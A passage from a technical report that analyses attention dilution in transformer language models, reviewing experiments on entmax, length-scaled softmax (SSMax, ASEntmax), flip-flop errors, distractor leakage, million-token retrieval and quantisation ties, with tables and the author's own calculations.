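The same example shows why switching to hard attention after training is risky: a temperature of zero would give the right key no weight. With ordinary softmax, the network can sometimes still answer correctly, for instance when another high-scoring item belongs to the right class and its weight plus the right key's exceeds the wrong item's. Veličković and colleagues add that the large matrices of a sharp head encourage overfitting, which makes a wrong item more likely to score highest on larger sets.

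Adaptive temperature changes neither the learned parameters nor the order of the scores, so in a network with one head, its gain must come entirely from sharper weights. The gain is statistically clear from 64 items upwards but small, at most 3.9 percentage points. It is a lower limit on the accuracy lost to dispersion, since a stronger rule might recover more. Directly separating the accuracy lost to dispersion from that lost to misranked scores would require counting how often the largest item has the highest score at each size. The experiment records the scores needed for this count, but the published accuracies do not include it.

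Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2B on thirty algorithms written out as text, but adding the rule only afterwards did not work well. Numbers in that benchmark often span several tokens, so concentrating attention on one token is the wrong goal. Using the rule during fine-tuning as well improved results on nearly all the algorithms. But fine-tuning also changes the queries and keys, so part of that improvement may come from better rankings of the tokens.

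### Weights of exactly zero

Some alternatives to softmax can give low-scoring keys no weight at all. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, study one called entmax. For a setting α above 1, it gives a key with score s the weight

max(0, (α−1)·s − τ)^(1/(α−1))

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to one. Any key with (α−1)·s below the threshold gets exactly zero. If every competitor is at least 1/(α−1) below the winner, the winner gets all the weight, however many competitors there are.

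On the five-token list 2, 5, 3, 7, 6, entmax with α = 1.5 gives the 7 a weight of 0.83, the 6 a weight of 0.17 and the other three tokens zero. Adding a million more 5s would not change these weights. Another 6 would take a share, because its gap of 1 from the top score is less than the gap of 2 needed for zero weight at this setting (own arithmetic).

Vasylenko and colleagues repeated the max-retrieval experiment. The accuracy of their softmax model, with the usual division by √d, fell from 99.2% at 16 items to 24.1% at 4,096. They also tested a much lower fixed temperature, a top-2 rule that keeps only the two highest scores, and two methods that scale the scores with n. The first, SSMax, is the log n rule introduced earlier. The second, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ before entmax with α = 1.5. Here δ is a constant, the model learns β, and the researchers set γ by hand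 for this task.

| Method | 16 items | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, usual scaling | 99.2% | 96.7% | 86.7% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.0004 | 99.2% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| SSMax | 99.4% | 97.8% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Top-2 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 48.3% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 99.4% | 97.4% | 89.9% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
| Entmax, α = 16 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
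| Entmax, α = 64 | 99.1% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 64.6% | 28.1% |
| ASEntmax, γ = 1 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 93.1% | 76.2% | 44.5% |
| ASEntmax, γ = 3 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| ASEntmax, γ = 4 | 99.3% | 97.6% | 91.3% | 73.6% | 45.9% |

Sharper attention helps up to a point, but Vasylenko and colleagues explain that a very large α can put all the weight on one key, which leaves entmax with no gradient to learn from. The advantage of γ = 3 over γ = 1 fits the shrinking differences in this task, since (log n)³ grows 27-fold from 16 to 4,096 items, while log n only triples (own arithmetic).

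The top-2 row is the most informative about ranking. Only two keys can receive weight, so attention cannot disperse over thousands of items, yet the model still gets 51.7% of the largest sets wrong. In those sets, the largest item must have scored below another item or nearly tied with one. The softmax model gets 75.9% wrong, but the difference does not measure dispersion exactly, because separately trained models may rank the items differently.

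Entmax cannot correct a wrong ranking, since a higher-scoring key always gets at least as much weight as a lower-scoring one. It can even make the error worse, because with α = 1.5 a right key that scores 2 or more below a wrong one gets exactly zero weight, while softmax would still give it some.

These comparisons probably overstate how well the best variants perform. For each method, the researchers report the single best model from three random seeds and several learning rates, and they choose checkpoints by accuracy at eight times the training length. Veličković and colleagues, by contrast, report averages over ten runs.

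### Scaling the scores with length

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) describes SSMax, which multiplies the scores by s·log n, where each head learns its own s. A key with a large enough lead then gains weight as the context grows, as in Chiang and Cholak's hand-built head. In SSMax, the lead must be more than 1/s.

Nakanishi chose the logarithm after an experiment that let a model learn how sharpness should depend on length. In a language model with 162 million parameters, each context size n from 1 to 1,024 had its own learnable value p_n, shared by all the heads. Each head could rescale p_n and add its own constant. All the p_n started at 1, and after training on about 52 billion tokens they were close to a linear function of log n.

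A shared value for all heads can hide differences between them. Vasylenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separate value for each head and found very different curves. They report that a power of log n fits better than log n, with R² values of 0.17 and −14 respectively. Neither number is strong evidence, because an R² of 0.17 means that the curve explains little of the variation, and a properly fitted curve with a free constant cannot have a negative R² on its own data. The −14 therefore suggests that the log n curve could have been fitted better.

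Nakanishi then trained full models on 1,024-token sequences and tested them on up to 20,000 tokens. SSMax lowered the training loss by only about 0.008, but its test loss stayed low up to roughly ten times the training length, while the standard model's rose. The SSMax models could also retrieve a planted piece of information "reasonably accurately" at up to ten times the training length, and they put much more attention on it than the standard model did.

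These models encode position with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Before the long tests, Nakanishi changed the RoPE setting 50-fold without further training. This damaged the standard model even on short texts, so dispersion alone does not explain its poor results on long ones. Each model also learned its own queries and keys, so SSMax may have improved the ranking of tokens as well as the sharpness of attention.

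Adding SSMax after training worked less well. Nakanishi set s to 0.168 so that the multiplier would average 1 over the lengths seen in training. With this value, scores are multiplied by 0.39 at 10 tokens and by 1.55 at 10,240 (own arithmetic). The small multiplier at short lengths probably explains why this model struggled with short contexts. Switching to SSMax for the last eighth of training gave results close to those of a model that used it from the start.

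In an independent retrieval test, Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters on 2,048-token contexts and then hid a short item in longer texts. In the simpler version of the test, the models retrieved the item in the following share of cases.

| Method | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| SSMax | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
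| Entmax | 99.8% | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

In this test, scaling with length mattered more than exact zeros, since entmax without scaling barely outperformed softmax. Every method did much worse on a harder version, where even ASEntmax succeeded only 25.4% of the time at 8K tokens. Exact zeros can also remove tokens that a model needs. On a copying task at 1,024 tokens, entmax scored 0.2% and softmax 99.4%. ASEntmax matched softmax there by learning negative exponents, which reduce the scaling as the input grows.

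A cleaner test keeps the trained model and changes only β. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* with a language model called HypeNet. They made HypeNet by converting most attention layers in Qwen3 models to recurrent layers, which process text through a running memory. The remaining attention layers use no position encoding. At inference, HypeNet multiplies the scores at position t by log(t + a)/log a. The researchers choose a after training by minimising the loss on ordinary documents.

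HypeNet was tested with three settings on retrieving an item from long texts. Without scaling, it performed poorly at lengths beyond those used in training. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 helped a fair amount, and the length-dependent factor worked best. For the smallest model, a is 500, so the factor passes 1.5 at about 10,700 tokens and reaches 1.90 at 128K (own arithmetic). The constant is therefore stronger than the length-dependent factor at short lengths and, if that factor is right, too weak at long ones.

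The learned parameters are identical in all three settings, so the improvement must start with sharper attention weights. Token rankings can still change in later layers, because their inputs depend on the output of earlier heads. The experiment therefore shows that the loss of sharpness causes part of the failure at long lengths, but it does not classify the remaining errors.

### Flip-flop errors

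Dilution only partly explains the errors that Liu and colleagues found with their 2023 flip-flop task, in which a transformer must recall the most recently written bit. They trained models on 512-token sequences with 80% ignore and 10% write instructions, then tested them on sparse sequences (98% ignore, 1% write) and dense ones (10% ignore, 45% write).

The transformers made occasional errors on both kinds. The error rate varied between random seeds and even between checkpoints of the same training run. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs, though it was trained on a twentieth of the data.

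The test sequences were no longer than the training sequences, so a larger n cannot have caused the errors. Sparse sequences contain only about 1.2 times as many ignore instructions as the training data, which raises the total weight on those instructions as much as narrowing the score gap by 0.20 would. The distance to the last write changes far more, from about 10 instructions to about 100. Dilution by older writes is a better candidate for the errors on dense sequences, since having 4.5 times as many writes has the same effect as narrowing the gap by 1.50 (own arithmetic).

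Liu and colleagues also rule out short memory as a simple explanation for the errors. A model limited to the most recent tokens would have to guess on most sparse sequences, but the transformers usually got these right, and short memory would not explain the errors on dense sequences. Liu and colleagues instead point to wrong rankings, in which an incorrect token gets the highest attention score. In a simplified one-layer model, they prove that even hard attention can put all its weight on the wrong write unless the learned matrices satisfy an exact condition.

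Training the models to have sharper attention cut the errors about tenfold but never eliminated them. This training also changes the scores and can improve the ranking, so the reduction does not show that dilution caused nine-tenths of the errors.

In later flip-flop experiments, accuracy depended heavily on position encoding. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 64 tokens. With RoPE, plain softmax had 97.2% accuracy on the sparse test at 256 tokens, 36.6% at 512 and 0% at 1,024. Dilution cannot explain zero accuracy, since guessing between the two bits would be right half the time. With ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance, accuracy with plain softmax stayed at or above 99.7% up to 32,000 tokens.

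ALiBi lowers each token's score in proportion to its distance, so if the tokens otherwise match equally well, the total weight of distant tokens has a fixed limit. With a penalty of 1/8 per token, an unlimited number of such tokens weighs as much as 8.5 copies of the nearest one (own arithmetic). The task suits this penalty because one instruction in ten is a write at every sequence length, so the most recent write is usually about 20 tokens back. The long sequences therefore test whether a head can ignore many distant tokens, but not whether it can find a distant write.

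## Measurements of gaps and leakage in language models

### Score ranges in Gemma

In an early measurement on full language models, Veličković and colleagues reported only the width of each head's score range. On the code file of about 4,000 tokens, the widths ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across the heads of Gemma 2B and from 0.09 to 32.74 across those of Gemma 7B. Using each width as the gap in the formula for competitors at one gap gives the largest share of attention that a single token could get (own arithmetic).

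| Head | Width | Largest possible weight on one of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, narrowest | 2.28 | 0.24% |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 6.9% |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 7B, narrowest | 0.09 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | almost 100% |

A head of average width must give at least 92% of its attention to tokens other than its top one. To give one token half the attention, a head needs a width of at least 8.29, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the average for Gemma 2B. Heads below this width aren't necessarily failing, since many may have no single token to pick out.

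These limits depend on whether the widths include the usual division by √d. They almost certainly do, although Veličković and colleagues define a score as the plain dot product. Gemma's keys have 256 entries, so widths measured without the division would have to be divided by 16. The widest head in Gemma 7B would then have a width of 2.05, and no head in either model could put more than about 0.2% of its attention on one token of the file (own arithmetic). But trained transformers commonly have heads that attend mostly to one nearby token.

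To estimate the actual leak, we need to know how far the relevant tokens score above the others.

### How far distractors score below the answer

*The First Drop of Ink* measured this for questions with a known source, placing the one passage that contains the answer among distractor passages of 100–150 tokens each, up to a total of 128,000 tokens. Easy distractors repeat a filler sentence about green grass and a blue sky. Hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returns for the question, after a language model has removed any that contain the answer.

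To find the retrieval heads, they computed each head's average score between the question's tokens and the answer passage's tokens, and kept the heads with the highest averages. They chose the heads using 50 questions and measured the gaps on another 150. The choice was stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of questions for the top 16 heads.

This selection rule could rank a head highly even if the head gives the answer passage no extra attention, because adding a positive constant to all of a head's scores raises their average without changing its attention. The measured gaps suggest that this was not a serious problem. In the chosen heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the answer passage scored about 7–10 above easy distractors and 2–3 above hard ones.

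The two gaps differ by 5.83 on average, the figure used earlier to estimate that one hard token adds as much to the softmax denominator as 340 easy ones. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was 6.52, which gives a ratio of about 680 (own arithmetic). In the 8B model, the difference fell from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were, so the ratio fell from about 2,980 to 60.

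All these gaps are averages over the tokens of a passage, so they do not show the effect of a few high-scoring tokens. If one token in a 125-token passage scores 10 higher than the rest, it raises the passage's average score by only 0.08 but multiplies the passage's total weight by 177 (own arithmetic). The same can happen in the answer passage, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 340.

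### Replacing 1% of the easy tokens

If a hard token counts as much as 340 easy ones, replacing 1% of the easy tokens with hard ones multiplies the distractors' total weight by 0.99 + 0.01 × 340, or about 4.4. Replacing 10% multiplies it by about 35, and replacing all of them multiplies it by 340.

The next table converts this into attention on the answer passage (own arithmetic), assuming a 125-token passage, 128,000 distractor tokens, and a score gap of 2.5 for hard tokens and 8.33 for easy ones. The last column is Llama-3.1-8B's measured accuracy at 128,000 tokens, averaged over the study's four question sets.

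| Hard share of distractors | Distractors' total weight, relative to all easy | Estimated attention on the answer passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80% | 86.3% |
| 1% | 4.4 | 48% | 82.6% |
| 2% | 7.8 | 34% | 79.0% |
| 5% | 18 | 18% | 75.1% |
| 10% | 35 | 10% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 137 | 2.9% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 340 | 1.2% | 65.6% |

Both curves fall steeply at first and then level off, but accuracy falls later. The first 1% of hard distractors causes 41% of the estimated loss of attention but only 18% of the loss of accuracy. By 10%, the figures are 88% and 76% (own arithmetic). The model seems to tolerate losing some attention on the answer, as a network with a comfortable readout margin would.

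Accuracy also stays at 66% when the answer passage has an estimated 1% of the attention. Leaked attention spread over a thousand different passages may do little harm, as in the copying heads discussed earlier. The model may also have learned many of the answers in training, since the questions are about general knowledge.

The size of the first drop differs a lot between models (averages over the four question sets, own arithmetic).

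| Model | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | All hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.1% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 82.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 63.0% | 42.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.8% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 78.4% |

More than half of the smallest model's total loss comes from the first 1%, compared with about a fifth of the largest model's. The researchers measured gaps only in the two Llama models, so it is unclear whether the larger Qwen model has wider gaps or is less affected by the same leak.

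### Removing distractors and sharpening attention

If hard distractors take nearly all the leaked attention, removing other passages should barely help. The researchers tested this by shortening 131,000-token contexts in two ways. They removed only hard passages from contexts that started with 80% hard passages and 20% random Wikipedia passages, and only random passages from contexts that started with the reverse mixture.

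Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both versions until about 47,000 tokens remained. At that point, the second version still contained all of its roughly 26,000 original hard tokens (own arithmetic). If random tokens had as little weight as the repeated filler, removing them would have barely changed the leak.

One possible explanation is that random passages compete much more strongly than the filler for which the researchers measured the gap. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 31.9% when all the distractors were random passages, compared with 59.1% for pure filler. The researchers favour another explanation, that a long context itself does harm. The two versions performed differently only below 47,000 tokens, where the first had almost no hard passages left and did better.

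When the researchers sharpened Llama-3.1-8B's attention by dividing its scores by 0.9, which widens every gap by 11%, accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. With a tenth of the distractors hard, this change would raise the estimated attention on the answer passage only from 10% to 13% (own arithmetic). It also affects every head besides the retrieval heads, including those that need to average. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether leakage in the retrieval heads causes the errors. Sharpening after training did help HypeNet, but at lengths beyond those it had trained on.

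### Attention on the evidence, trial by trial

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared attention leakage with model failures on each of 126,473 trials with five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Comparing them trial by trial can show whether a model fails on the same inputs on which its attention leaks, which averages over many questions cannot. Each text contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end.

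Liu measured the loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the right answer's probability fell, compared with a text with nothing added. A loss of 0.69 therefore means that the probability halved. To measure attention, Liu chose the eight heads that put the most weight on the evidence in the short text, then averaged their weight on it in each of the other texts.

Neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, barely reduced accuracy for most of the models. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or more up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu instead used statements in the same format as the evidence as filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

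The logarithm of the attention on the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length accounted for 2% to 8%. These figures cover a narrow range of lengths (512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens), but the pattern was similar from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in the two models that Liu tested at those lengths. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the evidence fell to about 35%, then rose steeply.

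Most of the harm came from statements about the same noun as the evidence. Liu drew each statement's noun at random from a list of 51 that included that one, so a long text contained several different codes for the river. When the codes did not conflict, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.34, and the number of other statements in the same format hardly affected it.

A conflicting statement matches the question as well as the evidence does. In the terms used earlier, the two tie for the highest score, and attention moves from one top-scoring token to another without leaking to lower-scoring ones. Nothing in the text marks which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. With c rival codes, the best strategy is to give each code a probability of 1/(1+c), which results in an average loss of log(1+c). The next table compares this with Liu's measurements for Qwen2.5-1.5B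 at 2,048 tokens; the last column is this report's own arithmetic.

| Rival codes | Measured average loss | Loss of a perfect reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | at least 1.95 |

More than half of the loss is unavoidable in most rows, and the share is larger in long texts. At 32,768 tokens there were about 50 rival codes on average, so a perfect reader would still have a loss of about 3.9, and the median loss was 4.76 (own arithmetic).

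Liu's main result therefore mostly concerns contradictory texts. In texts without a conflict, attention on the evidence explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in the loss, though there was little loss to explain. The effect of similar but non-conflicting statements in long texts remains unmeasured, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more with this kind of filler contained a conflict.

### Losses when the distractors are masked

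Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer inputs reduce performance even when the model cannot attend to distracting tokens. As Liu describes the experiment, they masked every distracting token but left the remaining tokens at their original positions. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 masked tokens. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so dilution cannot explain the drop.

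Liu repeated the experiment on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found a similar effect. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 11.3 to 17.7 percentage points when 7,500 or more masked tokens separated the question from the answer options.

But masking may do damage that ordinary text does not. In the code-retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 96–99% when it could attend to the neutral filler and only 48–54% when Liu masked the filler. Liu attributes this drop to the long jumps in position numbers that masking creates, which don't occur in training. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost much less accuracy from masking.

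This is a good reason not to treat the drop in accuracy with masked filler as the effect of length in retrieval, but the question remains open for reasoning tasks. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of the plain questions correctly. At 4,096 tokens, its score was 57.5% when it could attend to neutral filler, 53.9% when Liu masked that filler, and 36.0% when the added text was blank space that the model could attend to. Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU at greater lengths, so the larger drops there could come from length, the jumps in position, or both.

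### A million tokens of documents

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tracked attention in contexts of up to a million tokens. They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read a collection of documents and a question, then output the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. The model reads each document separately, and only the question can attend to all of them. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000.

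The next table shows results on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions. The two columns on the right are medians at layer 19, where the model's choice of first digit starts to form. The attention figures cover the six heads in that layer that carry the retrieval signal. The last column compares the size of the correct document's contribution with that of the layer's whole attention output.

| Documents | Right document returned | Attention on the right document | Its contribution to the output |
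|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 82.3% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 47.8% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 10.2% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 1.8% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The layer's output shrank by only 36% over this range, because content from wrong documents replaced content from the right one. The outputs for different questions also became more alike, with their median cosine similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.90 (1 means the same direction). Averaging over many documents would produce this effect.

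The number of documents explains less than half of the fall in attention to the right document that Gollapudi and colleagues attribute to attention dilution. In their figures, the log-odds of attending to the right document fell by 7.94 as the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000. If the score gaps had not changed, having twenty times as many documents would have lowered the log-odds by log 20, or 3.00, and left the right document with about 20% of the attention instead of 0.2% (own arithmetic). The other 4.94 came from a fall in the right document's score relative to the others.

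Part of that fall comes from how the researchers built the collections. The full collection has 24 hard negatives for each question, which are documents that resemble the right answer but are wrong. The collection of 500 contains the right documents for all 400 questions and only 100 others, so it averages 0.25 hard negatives per question. The number of hard negatives therefore grows about 96-fold between the two collections, while the total number of documents grows 20-fold (own arithmetic).

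The right document's highest score also dropped, from 25.3 to 13.9. Its keys cannot have changed much, since the model reads each document separately, so the query must have changed. By layer 19, the query already contains the output of earlier heads that attended to the whole collection, and leakage in those earlier layers may have degraded it.

Attention often ranks the wrong document first, as well as becoming less sharp. With 500 documents, at least one head at layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98% of questions. This fell to 33% with 5,000 documents and 8% with 10,000. (One row of the paper's results table lists this measure at 96–100% for every size, which contradicts the paper's analysis of the layers.) For most questions in the largest collection, raising β at that layer alone could not have ranked the right document first.

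Google's proprietary Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test without any special training. The researchers could access it only through its public interface, so they could not check whether its attention leaked in the same way.

### Sinks, rescaling and shortlists

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three remedies. The first is a sink, an extra learned term in the softmax denominator that has no value vector. When nothing matches a head's query, the sink can take the weight, so the head outputs little. The second is a variant of SSMax that multiplies scores by the log of the number of documents instead of log n. The third is a shortlist of the 256 documents with the highest scores at layer 16, and only these remain available to later layers.

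The table gives the share of questions for which the model returned a correct document from the largest collections. The last row shows results for a conventional search model built from the same base model. It compares the question with each document separately and uses no softmax across documents.

| Method | Natural Questions, 8,607 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
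| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| With sink | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| With SSMax | 30.3% | 16.5% | 56.8% |
| With shortlist | 34.6% | 18.8% | 78.5% |
| With SSMax and shortlist | 34.3% | 20.5% | 72.5% |
| Conventional search model | 39.6% | 20.2% | 79.5% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of the SSMax results, such as 17.8% instead of 16.5% on MS MARCO. With 400 questions, differences of two or three points could in any case be due to chance.

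A sink multiplies every document's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between the right document's weight and the others. It can still reduce the output of a head that fails to single out the right document. The small gains came from the sink's effect on training, since the researchers turned it off for the tests and turning it back on made almost no difference.

As the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, the right document's highest score at layer 19 rose by 7.06 with SSMax but fell by 11.45 in the ordinary model. SSMax raised the combined weight of the other documents even more, so the right document's log-odds still fell by 6.64. At 10,000 documents, the right document received a median of 2.0% of the attention with SSMax, about eleven times as much as without it.

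The shortlist is the most informative remedy because it uses the trained BlockSearch model as it stands. It kept the right document for 96% of the MS MARCO questions, although that document rarely ranked first. Keeping only 256 of the 10,000 documents from layer 17 onwards raised accuracy from 0.2% to 18.8%. Most of the damage must therefore occur in the later layers, and must be partly due to having too many documents there.

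This explains more of the total loss on HotpotQA than on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two documents, the shortlist recovered 78 of the 96.5 points lost as the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000. On MS MARCO it recovered about 19 of 95.6 (own arithmetic). The conventional search model, which has no shared softmax, also fell to 20.2% on MS MARCO, so most of the loss there probably comes from the difficulty of telling similar documents apart.

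The researchers also tested LIMIT, a set of short biographies in which the model must find a person who likes a given thing. With 10,000 biographies, SSMax alone found a correct person for 1.3% of the questions, and SSMax with the shortlist did so for 13.5%. Accuracy was still falling as the collection grew.

### Ties from low precision

Rounding can also take attention away from the right token. Developers often store a model's numbers in fewer bits to make it faster, a process called quantisation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes "attention score dilution", in which many keys with different scores round to the same quantised value and so tie.

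A common 8-bit floating-point format, with three bits for the fraction, can represent only even numbers between 16 and 32. If a head rounded its scores to this format, scores of 23.2 and 24.7 would both become 24. The higher-scoring key would lose its lead of 1.5, and its share of the pair's weight would drop from 82% to 50% (own arithmetic). Raising β after the rounding cannot separate the two keys.

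Quantising the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values makes the scores coarser indirectly. NVIDIA compared three levels of precision for these matrices in Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. All three versions also used 4-bit numbers in most of the feed-forward layers and stored keys and values in 8 bits. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the 16-bit model, in percentage points.

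| Benchmark | 16-bit | 8-bit, one scale per small block | 8-bit, one scale per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks | −0.52 | +0.15 | −0.83 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | −0.76 | −0.90 | −0.34 |
| AA-LCR | +1.12 | −0.12 | +1.56 |
| MRCR-128k | −2.81 | −2.65 | −3.63 |

Only MRCR-128k, which requires the model to tell similar items apart by their position in a long text, shows a clear loss. Small differences in score are likely to matter in this task. But most of the loss is present even when the query, key and value matrices keep 16 bits. The coarsest setting adds only 0.82 points to the loss, about as much as the standard error of each figure (own arithmetic). The loss could come from the 8-bit stored keys, which also affect the scores, or from the 4-bit layers. The benchmark results do not include a count of tied keys, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

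### Attention weights as evidence of cause

A low attention weight on the right token can predict a wrong answer without causing it, because both can have a common cause. For example, an earlier layer might build a poor representation, which produces a query that gives the right key a low score. The same representation could have led to a wrong answer by another route, even if the key had scored high. Liu therefore describes the trial-by-trial evidence as predictive and not causal.

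A token's attention weight can also overstate its contribution to a head's output. Many heads in BlockSearch put much of their attention on the first token of every document, which is always the same word. At layer 19, this token made up only 21% of the output's size with 500 documents and 35% with 10,000. Gollapudi and colleagues avoided this error by measuring each token's weighted value vector, but later layers may still not use the head's output.

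The choice of heads also matters, because Liu selected them by their behaviour in short texts, and different heads could do the same work in long ones. The model might then still answer correctly while the selected heads put little attention on the evidence, which would weaken the measured relationship.

A direct test would run a model on a long text and replace only the attention weights in a few chosen heads with those from a short version of the same text. If the model then gave the right answer, the leak in those heads would be a cause of the error. Changing the temperature throughout the network is a much less specific test because it alters every head. The shortlist is closer to a direct test because it removes competing documents without retraining. But it also returns the later layers to 256 documents, the number they had in training, so it cannot separate the effect of a smaller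 softmax denominator from that of a familiar input size.
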